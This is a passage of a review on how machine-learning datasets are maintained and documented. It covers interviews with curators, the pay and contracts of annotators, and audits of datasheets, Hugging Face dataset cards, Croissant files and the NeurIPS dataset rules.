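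The interviewees who worked in industry maintained internal systems for their own safety evaluations instead of using published benchmarks. These systems drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). This is consistent with companies maintaining the data that serves their own products and leaving public data to others. But the evidence comes from a handful of people, whom the researchers found through social media and their own professional contacts.

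Money came up at every stage in the interviews by Zhao and colleagues. One curator had trouble finding medical experts to label scans, even at 75 to 100 dollars an hour. Another said it was hard to convince anyone to spend thousands on a dataset of recordings. One interviewee said that no university or company wants to spend millions more every year to maintain a dataset, though many datasets would cost far less to maintain. Zhao and colleagues want funders to invest in maintenance and to treat long-term maintenance plans as a research contribution worth funding.

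Their sample may make the shortage look worse than it is for datasets in general. Diverse data from well-paid contributors costs more than data scraped from the web, so people who try to make fair datasets are likely to run out of money sooner. Most interviewees also worked at universities. Sony, which makes products that use machine learning, funded the research, though only researchers at Arizona State University conducted the interviews and knew the participants' names.

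### Who benefits from documentation

Readers of documentation gain more from it than its writers do, at least in health research. For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, lawyers and machine learning researchers, to adapt the datasheet to medical data. All 21 said they would use such a document if a dataset came with one, but they were less sure why anyone would write it.

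One interviewee said that the field has no good incentives for crediting people who create datasheets, which document datasets. Another thought that promotion committees should ask how many datasets a candidate has shared, which would reward releasing data but not maintaining it. Sambasivan and colleagues go further and propose that employers count documentation and dataset repairs in promotions, much as they already reward good software engineering.

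Some interviewees doubted that credit would be enough. One imagined a creator who wanted to hide a dataset's oddities. Another suggested either a reward or a penalty, such as refusing data that doesn't meet a common standard. A rule like that would work even on creators who don't care about credit, provided someone checked the answers.

Documentation can directly benefit the person who writes it by reducing the number of questions they have to answer. One interviewee reported getting about ten emails a day asking where to find information in a dataset or how to extract it. If each reply takes five minutes, that is 50 minutes a day. A document that took 80 hours to write and halved the number of emails would save that much time in about 190 working days, or roughly nine months. This benefit is limited to popular datasets, because creators of obscure ones get few such emails.

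One of the experts also said that few institutions plan regular updates to their medical datasets. They release a dataset, gather more data and then decide to release it again. Other researchers add to the confusion by making their own versions. MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of hospital records, has several, and some have become popular themselves. Rostamzadeh and colleagues don't expect the original creators to document every version and hope the community will do it. They don't explain why community members would do this work when they have even less to gain from it than the creators.

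### What AI has changed and what it hasn't

Most of these interviews took place before companies widely used AI to make and check data. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on more recent interviews, held between April and June 2026 with 16 practitioners at nine organisations. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, so many of their employers had a strong commercial reason to keep data in good order.

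One big change is the use of models to check data. An engineer described road scenes recorded with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. The dataset had far too many labels for people to check, so the team trained a model on the labels, ran it over the whole dataset, and had people correct the sequences where its predictions differed most from the labels. This makes careful checking cheaper because people spend their time where errors are likely.

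However, the model learned from the same kind of labels it is checking, so it tends to miss mistakes that are consistent throughout the data. It would also have missed the errors in German Credit's code table, because its input would have contained only the codes.

Models also generate much of the data. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 AI practitioners and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States, between May and August 2024. The practitioners used model-generated (synthetic) data at nearly every stage of development, partly because data from people is scarce and expensive. But they found it hard to define good synthetic data, and they mostly checked it by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" some examples. Using synthetic data therefore shifts some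 of the cost from collecting data to checking it, which people already neglect.

The practitioners in Gopinath and colleagues' study disagreed about how far to trust synthetic data. One warned that examples generated from a few real ones stay close to them, so the dataset grows without covering the difficult cases between categories. Another trusted computer-generated scenes more than outdoor depth measurements because the measurements were unreliable. Maintainers now have to record which examples are real and which are synthetic.

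AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can store notes from earlier work and use them later. This kind of data barely existed when Sambasivan and colleagues did their interviews. In one case, a coding agent's memory became corrupted, and its responses were strange until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. The fault was in notes that had built up during use, which no dataset card or version number would have covered. Only three of the 16 interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, so it is too early to tell how much upkeep it will need.

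Legal status has also become part of data quality, at least for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. One interviewee's organisation accepted text for training only if it was covered by a permissive licence or an explicit contract. Another interviewee pointed out that deleting someone's record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

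Other problems have hardly changed since 2020. A team studying car crashes had data on 10,000, but the worst crashes destroy the recording equipment. According to the interviewee, the missing tenth accounted for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. Like the poaching records, the dataset looked large and useful but lacked the most important cases.

The other old problem is ownership. Teams looked after their own data source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. These organisations had paid staff and managers who could have given someone the job, which weakens the argument that a company will maintain data well simply because it benefits from doing so.

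Gopinath and colleagues warn that their sample leans towards the car industry and that recruiting through professional networks may have favoured people with similar backgrounds. They also didn't compare companies that had a single data owner with companies that didn't, so the interviews can't show how much an owner would help.

### How far the accounts agree

The best-supported finding is that data work has low prestige. Interviewees reported this to Sambasivan, Orr and Crawford, and Zhao, and the health experts made a similar point about documentation. The agreement is impressive because the interviewees ranged from Indian startup founders to creators of famous benchmarks. But the later studies by Orr and Crawford and by Zhao and colleagues are not fully independent of Sambasivan's, whose title was already a well-known summary of the problem when they cited it. Some interviewees may have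 been repeating a familiar complaint.

Nearly as many accounts mention a shortage of time, though the reasons differ. Startups had to satisfy investors and meet deadlines, while academics wanted to get on with their research. Several health experts weighed the time a datasheet would take against its likely impact. These accounts don't show how many hours people had for documentation or how many they would have needed.

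*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* argues that datasets decline because their creators move on. Interviews provide less evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues' sample makes it plausible, since 19 of the 30 curators were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, who usually hold temporary posts. However, Zhao and colleagues interviewed the curators only once and didn't track what happened to their datasets after they moved on.

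Some important claims each come from a single study. Only Sambasivan and colleagues report that field workers made up data, and only Orr and Crawford report the fear that reviewers punish honesty about limitations. These accounts are enough to justify investigating the problems, but they can't show how many datasets are affected.

All seven studies also rely on people's descriptions of their own work. People who spend months cleaning data have an obvious reason to think that work deserves more recognition, and people in many other jobs would probably say the same about theirs. A fairer test would ask model builders the same questions and compare both groups' budgets, working hours and promotions. Interviewing dataset creators again five years after release could also show who, if anyone, still answers emails about the dataset.

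## Studies of annotators' pay and working conditions

Most of the people in those interviews plan, build or use datasets. They usually pay others to label the data, and those annotators learn which examples are difficult and how to label them. Research on annotators' jobs helps show why so little of that knowledge reaches the documentation and whether better pay would change this.

### How labelling is bought

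On a crowdwork platform, a client divides the labelling into small tasks and offers them to anyone who qualifies. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Toloka set a fixed price per task. Clients on Prolific estimate how long the task takes and offer a minimum payment based on an hourly rate. With a fixed price, the hourly wage depends on the worker's speed. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of paired news articles, paid annotators $0.26 per pair on Toloka and aimed to match Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. At that price, an annotator earns the minimum wage by finishing a pair about every 14 minutes, and earns less if hard pairs take longer.

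Outsourcing firms put annotators under human managers instead. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) followed two such firms, given the pseudonyms Alamo and Action Data, for two and a half years. Alamo, in Buenos Aires, had about 400 data workers on steady salaries, and one e-commerce company requested 90 per cent of its projects. Action Data, in Sofia, paid by the image, video or annotation. By November 2021, workers in Syria did 90 per cent of its projects, and a partner organisation there recruited them. A client's question about a label therefore had to pass through both organisations to reach the worker who had chosen it.

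Universities also hire annotators directly. For *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a research group hired four students on short-term service contracts worth €912.60 each. The payment covered about 50 hours of annotating documents, but no time for questions that might come up later.

Annotators often don't know who the client is or what the data is for. At Alamo, clients asked for confidentiality, so managers either kept the project documents vague or restricted who could read them. Clients can have good reasons for secrecy. One Alamo project produced images of false identity cards to train a program that screens IDs, and a detailed account of how the workers made them would help forgers.

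### What is lost at delivery

Annotation instructions never cover every case. Action Data's Syrian annotators labelled thermal video from a harbour for researchers at a Nordic university, who wanted an automatic alarm for accidents such as people falling into the water. Crowded images were hard to label, especially when people or objects were close together, and poor image quality doubled the work. If an annotator chose to mark two overlapping figures as one person throughout the footage, a later user who noticed would need to know whether this was a mistake or a rule.

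A dataset's user may have nobody to ask about a labelling rule once the client has accepted the files, the payments have stopped and the annotators have moved on to other work. If nobody wrote the rule down, the user has to guess it from the labels or pay for new ones. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of annotation for computer vision, describes how, without documentation, practical knowledge of the data often stays with the workers and can disappear when they leave. Miceli, Yang and colleagues add in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* that companies rarely document the judgement calls behind their image data.

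Annotators can leave quickly. In an Egyptian survey, most had been on their platforms for less than seven months. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), based on 1,675 questionnaires from Spanish-speaking Latin America, found that pandemic restrictions pushed people into platform work in 2021. A year later, bad economic conditions still gave people a reason to do this work in Argentina and Venezuela, but not elsewhere in the region.

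Grömping could correct the German Credit codes because old papers described where the data came from. Labels made by anonymous workers on a confidential project may have no such papers. This matters less for simple tasks, such as marking whether a photo contains a dog, because a new annotator would probably make the same choices.

### What annotators earn

Three recent surveys cover workers in Africa. In December 2025, Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, 120 of whom had done labelling (*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 2026). Raymond, Neveux and colleagues received about 700 answers to most of their questions from people who do small tasks on platforms (*Data Work in Egypt*, 2025). Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues worked with a union of content moderators and received 81 responses, mostly from Kenya (*Mapping Data Labour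 Supply Chain in Africa*, 2025).

The table compares their findings with the rates that three research projects paid. Two of the projects are *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which used crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, and *BanTMedQA* (2026), which had doctors write and rate answers to medical questions from Bangladesh.

| Workers | Pay | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan data workers (Wilson and colleagues) | Most often $200–300 a month | National average: $540 a month |
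| Egyptian platform workers (Raymond and colleagues) | $1.22 an hour; $58.76 a month | National average: $1.01 an hour; minimum wage: $147 a month |
| Mostly former content moderators (Pidoux and colleagues) | $251–500 a month for 34 of 58 | Kenyan average: $590 a month |
| Crowdworkers on Prolific (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) | $12 an hour | 1.6 times the US minimum wage |
| Students on short contracts (*From Variance to Invariance*) | €18.30 an hour | Student assistants: €13.52–15.21 an hour |
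| Doctors (*BanTMedQA*) | 360–450 taka an hour (roughly $3–4) | 4–30 per cent above a new government doctor's pay |

Monthly and hourly figures can give different impressions of pay. The Egyptians earned less than half the monthly minimum wage, yet their hourly rate was slightly above the national average. They spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, and nearly half had another job. In Kenya, about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone there who earned $250 a month at 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour.

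Raymond and colleagues compare their hourly figure with the $4.43 that the International Labour Organization reported in 2018, and conclude that rates have not changed. The comparison can't show a trend, because the older survey covered workers in 75 countries. The pay that workers consider acceptable also varies by platform. *In Crowd Veritas* reports that, for long-running studies, workers on Mechanical Turk wanted about $13 an hour on average, those on Prolific $10.50 and those on Toloka $8.50.

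The two surveys in Kenya may overstate how bad conditions are. Wilson and colleagues recruited through a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective. Pidoux and colleagues recruited through the union, and their co-authors include five union officers who had worked at two of the main outsourcing firms. Of their 81 respondents, 67 were unemployed and only three had worked exclusively as labellers, so the pay figures may be several years old and mostly reflect content moderation. Pidoux and colleagues call their survey exploratory.

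Its questions about contracts are still useful. Of the 63 people who answered, 15 had contracts of less than three months, 14 had contracts of more than a year, and seven had no contract. Fourteen of the 15 people with the shortest contracts worked at Sama, a large outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, but so did 18 of the 20 people whose contracts had been renewed three or more times. People on short contracts don't always leave quickly, but the firm can let them go soon after a client ends the work.

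Annotators' fear can also keep what they know out of the records. Fairwork, a research project that rates companies on working conditions, reported "a broader culture of fear" at Sama, though it said that managers engaged with its findings and committed to improvements. In the union survey, 52 of 63 people feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. An annotator in that position is unlikely to tell a client that the instructions are wrong.

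### Lawyers, doctors and engineers

In a newer market, professionals earn far more for training AI. AI companies hire people who work in finance and advertising to write down what a good answer looks like, because a computer can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can check whether code runs.

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised rates differ greatly between platforms. The job board AITraining.jobs collects them in *The AI Training Rate Card*. On 4 December 2026, the median hourly rate for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get, and the two companies may be hiring for very different jobs.

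A feature by 凤凰网 about the data company Mercor, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes the experience of Katya, a former journalist who asked for a pseudonym. She and several hundred others on a project wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good, but her managers called the customer only "the client" and never explained the project's purpose. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. Mercor soon offered her another project, with an online induction 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

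Higher pay didn't bring Katya steady work, but one cancelled project isn't enough to establish what is normal at a company that reports about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. Many of these workers may not plan to stay long. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes workers including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates who can't find work.

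A list of criteria preserves much more of an expert's reasoning than a label does, because a later reader can see why one answer was better than another. In that sense, expensive expert work produces better records than cheap labelling. But the client paid for the criteria as part of the product because it wanted them for training. It might not pay for notes on how the dataset was made, or let anyone else read them.

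### Writers who received nothing

Annotators are paid, but most of the text that large language models learn from comes from people who wrote it for other reasons and received nothing from the developers. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch.

They compared 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. For the cost of training each model, they used existing estimates that include hardware, electricity and, in some cases, salaries. For the data, they assumed that people write 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

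cost of data = (number of words ÷ 1,800) × $3.85

A 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and a trillion words about $2.1 billion. For every model, the data would cost at least ten times as much as the training. Kandpal and Raffel give the range as 10 to 1,000 times, though their own figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000 times. The data cost exceeded a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten organisations they compared, and all of it at three.

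The estimate of writing costs is deliberately low. It includes no time for thinking or research, and it puts the cost of writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, although producing the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

Kandpal and Raffel also discuss objections to paying for training data. A programmer who learns something from a blog post and gets a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise, and a model arguably learns from text in a similar way. Compulsory payment could also leave only the richest companies able to train models. They suggest royalties to spread the cost over time.

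A further objection is that the cost of writing a text again is a poor guide to what a developer should pay to train a model on it. Most of the writers had already written their pages for other reasons, and training on a page doesn't use it up. Developers who had to pay by the word would also buy much less text. The estimate is good evidence that models depend on an enormous amount of unpaid work, but it doesn't establish how much anyone is owed.

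Paying writers would require better records. Developers usually store a page's address and the time they copied it, but not who wrote it. Web pages can include a tag with the author's name, but few do, and a name alone isn't enough to send someone money.

### Documentation made with data workers

Miceli and colleagues studied two outsourcing companies that were trying to keep better records. They held 33 interviews with workers, managers and clients, then ran five workshops in which data workers helped redesign the documents.

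In 2019, Alamo mostly documented its workers' mistakes, which it turned into a scoreboard that the whole company could see. After criticism from the researchers, it began to keep a wiki for each project, with the tools, procedures and lessons learned, so that less knowledge would be lost when workers left. Some clients checked the pages and added to them. But Alamo's staff had to write and update them, and finding the necessary information often took weeks. Some workers didn't know they were allowed to read the wikis.

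Action Data had no standard guidelines in 2019. A year later it had steady clients and long projects, so it needed better records and had to keep training people. It designed three forms: one to define the work, one to describe the dataset and one to review problems afterwards. Managers were to complete them in English, which most of the Syrian annotators couldn't read.

The workers at both firms wanted a dated log of changes, guidance on difficult cases, and a review at the end of each project. They also wanted to know who the client was and what the data was for. In one exercise, the Nordic researchers imagined what annotators would ask. They thought of labels and difficult cases but forgot about pay, which the actual annotators raised immediately.

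The study covers only two firms, both of which recruit from poor communities as part of their mission. Alamo's managers attended its workshops, and the company declined to hold a session for workers alone, so workers there may not have spoken freely. The researchers also did not measure whether the datasets became easier to correct. The study does show that annotators know what a maintainer would need to record, and that some of them want to record it.

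In the Data Workers' Inquiry, the workers do the research themselves. Miceli explains in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that the project pays them as researchers and lets them choose their own questions and methods. The project's first 16 pieces came from Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Lebanon, Brazil and Germany. In two of them, Yasser Alrayes and a worker using the pseudonym Ruba link exploitative conditions and poor training to the quality of the data. The project openly aims to help workers organise, and its contributors were not a random sample, so their accounts are evidence of how bad conditions damage data but not of how often this happens.

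*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which annotators did more than label data. Before Myanmar's 2020 election, the researchers paid eight local people to help shape the research, label Facebook posts for hate speech and then check the models trained on them. The people who had made the difficult labelling decisions were therefore still involved when the models failed. But Facebook's terms didn't allow the researchers to share the dataset, so other people could reuse their method but not maintain the data.

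### Low pay or short contracts

Low pay could cause poor records because annotators paid only for finished labels lose money when they stop to write notes. Three quarters of the Egyptian workers depended on platform income to pay their bills, so they had little time for unpaid work. At Action Data, the Syrian workers complained that managers divided a project's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done, which meant that nobody earned more by being more careful than the others.

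Secrecy and short contracts explain more of the evidence than low pay does. Alamo built its wikis while paying the legal minimum wage, which left its workers below the poverty line. Action Data's records improved once it had steady clients, though its workers were still unhappy with their pay. Confidentiality kept Alamo's documents vague, and a higher wage wouldn't have changed that. Katya was happy with her pay and still lost her project within days. These are only a few cases, and nobody varied pay while keeping the contract the same, which would be the proper test.

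Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also known as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) that raising pay may even do harm, because payment can replace people's own interest in a task. They add that splitting work into tiny pieces hides its purpose. Workers then look for shortcuts, such as having a language model do the task, and clients respond with more money and tighter control, which reduces interest further. They cite, among other evidence, a classic experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward later spent less time drawing by choice than the others, and their pictures were slightly worse.

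Santy and colleagues would rather collect data from activities that people enjoy, such as games. Players of the ESP Game, released in 2004, produced millions of image labels for fun. But Santy and colleagues concede that they know of no game that has kept supplying machine learning data over the long term.

The argument that payment displaces enjoyment probably applies well to volunteers, such as Wikipedia's editors, but less well to people who label data for a living. In the Egyptian survey, 83 per cent of respondents said they did the work mainly out of financial necessity, so most had little enjoyment to lose. The argument about tiny tasks is stronger, because it also applies to people who need the money.

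Clients could pay directly for records of annotators' decisions. *CrossNews-UA* did this on a small scale by paying $0.15 for useful comments from annotators whose answers were overruled by a majority vote. Paying the four students in *From Variance to Invariance* for two more hours each to write down their hardest decisions would have cost about €146 in total, or 4 per cent of their combined earnings. Keeping all four available for two hours a month over the following year would have cost about €1,760, nearly half of the original bill. For most datasets, the written notes seem the better purchase, provided the contract allows the annotators to write them and the client to publish them.

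## Documentation: what audits find and what requirements change

An annotator's notes help later users only if someone publishes them with the data. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed methods for documenting AI data, models and systems, along with 21 empirical studies of how documentation works in practice. The datasheet, the dataset card and Croissant matter most for shared datasets. A leading conference has required documentation since 2021, and lawmakers have since introduced requirements too, so voluntary documentation can now be compared with required documentation.

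### What each format records

To fill in a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer seven groups of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The maintenance questions come down to these:

- Who supports, hosts and maintains the dataset, and how can users contact them?
- Is there an erratum, meaning a list of known errors?
- Will there be updates, how often, from whom, and how will users hear about them?
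- If the data describes people, is there a limit on how long anyone may keep it?
- Will older versions remain available, and if not, how will users learn that they are obsolete?
- Can other people add to the dataset, and will anyone check their additions?

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to answer the questions in a datasheet before they distribute the data. They worded the questions to discourage plain yes-or-no answers. They spread the legal and ethical questions across the datasheet because product teams tended to avoid them when they were all in one section. Nobody has to check the answers, and Gebru and colleagues don't intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

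Dataset creators write their answers about maintenance at release, so these answers are also promises. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, analysed ten datasheets they had picked as good examples. One belongs to DynaSent, a dataset for testing whether programs can tell positive opinions from negative ones. Its creators answered the question about an erratum with "Not at present, but we will create one as necessary". This is sensible at release, but an audit would count the question as answered even if nobody ever recorded an error.

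Dataset cards on Hugging Face are usually less demanding. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) reproduces the template that the site's community recommended at the time. It has five sections (description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information) with 17 subsections. None is about maintenance, so a creator could complete the whole card without mentioning who will fix errors. The closest subsections are for naming the people who collected the data and thanking whoever added it to the site.

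Croissant files are meant for software as well as people. Each one gives the dataset's name, licence and creators, lists its data files, records each column's name and data type, and marks which examples are for training and which for testing. It can also include a checksum for each data file, a short code that changes whenever the file's contents do. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) removed a file and renamed a column in test datasets, and software that compared the data with the Croissant file detected both changes. Such checks can help with upkeep by warning users that their copy differs from the one the creators described. A "Responsible AI" extension adds 20 fields on subjects such as collection, annotation and limitations, including one for a maintenance plan.

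None of these formats would have prevented the errors in German Credit. A Croissant file could correctly record that the housing column contains codes. A card would probably have repeated the faulty table, with "own" next to the code that means "rent". Both would have looked complete. A datasheet's erratum question is the natural place to mention Grömping's correction, but someone would have had to update the answer after 2019.

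### Cards on Hugging Face

Yang and colleagues examined the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected the cards of all public datasets created there up to 2 September 2026. Together they give a rough picture of three and a half years of growth:

| | March 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 24,065 | 1,028,533 |
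| With a card file | 14,011 (58.2%) | 731,062 (71.1%) |
| With any text in the card | 7,433 (30.9%) | Not counted |
| Without a card file | 10,054 | 297,471 |

A larger share of datasets now has a card file, but the number without one has grown about thirtyfold. The 2026 count includes empty files, which made up nearly half of all card files in 2023. If that proportion hasn't changed, about 38 per cent of datasets now have a card with text in it.

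Documentation is much better for the datasets that people use. In 2023, the 31 per cent of datasets with text in their cards received 95 per cent of all downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with such cards, 86 per cent had something under all five of the template's headings, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. Since 82 datasets accounted for 80 per cent of downloads, most of the undocumented ones were probably personal experiments, copies or abandoned uploads, and there seems little reason to pay to document them.

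Yang and colleagues can't tell whether good cards attract users or users lead to good cards. Creators of a popular dataset have more reason to write documentation, if only to receive fewer emails. Well-funded institutions may also produce both better data and better cards. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports no link, across 16 model cards, between how elaborate the headings were and how often people downloaded the models. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to expect longer cards to bring more users.

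Even good cards contain little about problems. In the top 100, the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, bias and other limitations, made up 2.1 per cent of the text, while description and structure made up about 70 per cent. Creators already know the structure of their data, and users need it to load the files. Finding a bias takes extra work, and admitting it may put people off.

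According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 11,682 popular dataset cards and found that only 3.47 per cent described the source of the data and 6.81 per cent had a section on bias and limitations. These figures are compatible with the high completion rate of 2023, which covered just 100 cards nearer the top of the popularity ranking. They suggest that good documentation is rare among popular datasets further down the ranking.

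Licences are often missing too, and a company may be unable to use data if it can't establish the terms. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an audit led by Shayne Longpre, which found that more than 70 per cent of the datasets it covered on Hugging Face and GitHub had no licence listed. They also cite a study in which only 27.6 per cent of datasets on Hugging Face declared a licence that software could read. Choosing a licence from a menu takes a minute, so a lack of money or time is a poor explanation. Some creators may not know which licence they are entitled to give, especially if they copied the material from other websites.

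On Hugging Face in 2026, 66.4 per cent of models had a card file, compared with 71.1 per cent of datasets. Declared, machine-readable licences were more common for models, at 37.8 per cent, than for datasets. This evidence suggests that people who upload models neglect documentation about as much as people who upload datasets, although the usual complaint is that data gets less care. Many uploaded models may be minor variations on existing ones, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the best-funded models and datasets differ.

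Hugging Face also hosts small applications called Spaces, and 99.5 per cent of them have a card file, because a Space can't run without the settings in its card. A platform can get people to create a file by making it compulsory, but a card containing only settings meets this requirement.

### The rules at NeurIPS

The Datasets and Benchmarks track at NeurIPS has required documentation since it opened in 2021. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a test of how well vision systems spot unexpected objects, includes answers to an early version of the checklist, which recommended datasheets but also accepted other formats. The paper came with a full datasheet, and both parts of the data were posted on Zenodo, each with its own DOI.

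It also included a rule on preservation. In the version in *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which presents a dataset of play from the computer game NetHack, authors are to make clear that the data will be available for a long time, which they could do by using a repository or by explaining how they would preserve the data themselves. The rule covers storage but not the correction of errors.

*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 of the track's dataset papers: all those from 2021 and 2022, and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. The share of papers that came with datasheets rose from 48 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2022, then fell to 53 per cent in 2023. These are minimum figures, because the review didn't count datasheets that authors had posted elsewhere.

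Authors who skipped the datasheet could have used another format. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) looked for a datasheet or equivalent document for 25 randomly chosen datasets from the same three years and found none for six of them. This suggests that about a quarter of datasets passed peer review without meeting the requirement, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly a half. Some of the 19 documents they found were adapted from standard templates in ways that left out essential details, and some contained statements the researchers couldn't verify.

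The preservation rule had a limited effect too. Personal or laboratory websites were the most common hosts in Wu and colleagues' review (44 papers), and 32 papers used Google Drive. Neither has a standard place for descriptions and version numbers. For several datasets, the reviewers couldn't find an address in the paper or its supplement and had to use a search engine. One dataset's published links had already stopped working, although its creators had a new copy on Zenodo. Licence information was missing for either 30 or 36 papers (the review gives both figures).

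There is better news in a comparison with journals that publish descriptions of scientific datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) covers 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track between 2021 and 2023:

| Information in the paper | NeurIPS track | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 65.08% | 8.14% |
| Social concerns | 58.36% | 12.35% |
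| Speech context, for language data | 72.22% | 17.21% |
| Infrastructure | 95.59% | 73.66% |

The NeurIPS requirements may explain some of this difference, but the two groups of authors also write for different readers. NeurIPS authors expect their data to be used for machine learning, which someone publishing soil measurements may never have considered. Comparing similar papers from before and after a new rule would give stronger evidence, but the track has had documentation rules since its first year, so none of its papers predate them.

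Wu and colleagues found ethical disclosures in only 40 per cent of papers from the same years, compared with the 58 per cent with social concerns in the table. Audit results evidently depend on what auditors count. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to judge quality. Their rubric, based on library and archive practice, has 19 dimensions, each with a minimum and a higher standard. When three raters applied the higher standard for ethics to the same dataset, one gave it full marks, one partial marks and one none. Another rater took "reliability" to mean that the dataset would remain available, whereas archivists use it to mean that the dataset accurately represents the facts.

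The raters disagreed on 32 per cent of ratings in a training round and 7 per cent in the last round. They revised the instructions between rounds. In the last round, they also discussed each other's ratings and could change their own, which may explain part of the drop. Conference reviewers, who have many papers to read and no such training, would probably agree less.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues for replacing open-ended questions with measurable criteria. It proposes ten aspects of data quality, such as how the creators checked the labels and whether anyone could reproduce the dataset. People used the criteria to rate 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track, and language models rated papers from other conferences. Fixed criteria should make reviewers more consistent, but reviewers would still be assessing what authors wrote about the data, not the data itself.

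### From checklist to Croissant

By 2025, NeurIPS required a Croissant file with every new dataset submitted to the track. Software can test whether the file is valid, so authors can't satisfy this rule with a vague sentence, as they could with the earlier ones.

The Croissant requirement seems to have changed where people put their data. Between 2021 and 2023, only 20 of the 238 papers in Wu and colleagues' review used Hugging Face. Al Attrach and colleagues report that about two thirds of the public datasets in the 2025 track were hosted there, with the rest on Kaggle, GitHub, Dataverse, Zenodo and DOI registries. The likely reason is that Hugging Face automatically produces a Croissant file for uploaded data. The site was also growing quickly, so some authors would have moved anyway.

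The move to Hugging Face may matter more for upkeep than the Croissant file. Hugging Face records each change to a dataset's files and gives each dataset a public discussion page where users can report problems. A Google Drive folder has no comparable public record. Maintenance still depends on someone reading users' reports.

The rule also made submission harder for some authors. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) cites post-acceptance surveys for the 2025 track in which 16 per cent of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly because of hosting constraints or trouble generating Croissant files. Hospitals and companies often can't upload their data to a public site. For 2026, NeurIPS extended the requirement to the Responsible AI fields, which a platform can't fill in from the files alone.

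### How much the fields contain

Hundreds of thousands of datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and elsewhere now have Croissant files. Since the platforms generate most of the basic information, this number mainly measures the spread of their software rather than how many creators have described their data.

Even the automatically generated part can be wrong. Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven open datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and compared the resulting files with those from their own tool. The platforms sometimes recorded numerical identifiers as text, and they left the structure empty for some satellite images and heart recordings. The researchers had a reason to look for difficult cases because their tool competes with the platforms' tools. Ordinary tables probably cause fewer problems.

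Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers that describe popular datasets to find out how much creators could have written in 30 Croissant fields, 10 basic and 20 from the Responsible AI extension. The average paper had information for 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64 per cent. A language model made this judgement without human review for 500 of the papers. People checked the other 102, which had information for 21.7 fields on average.

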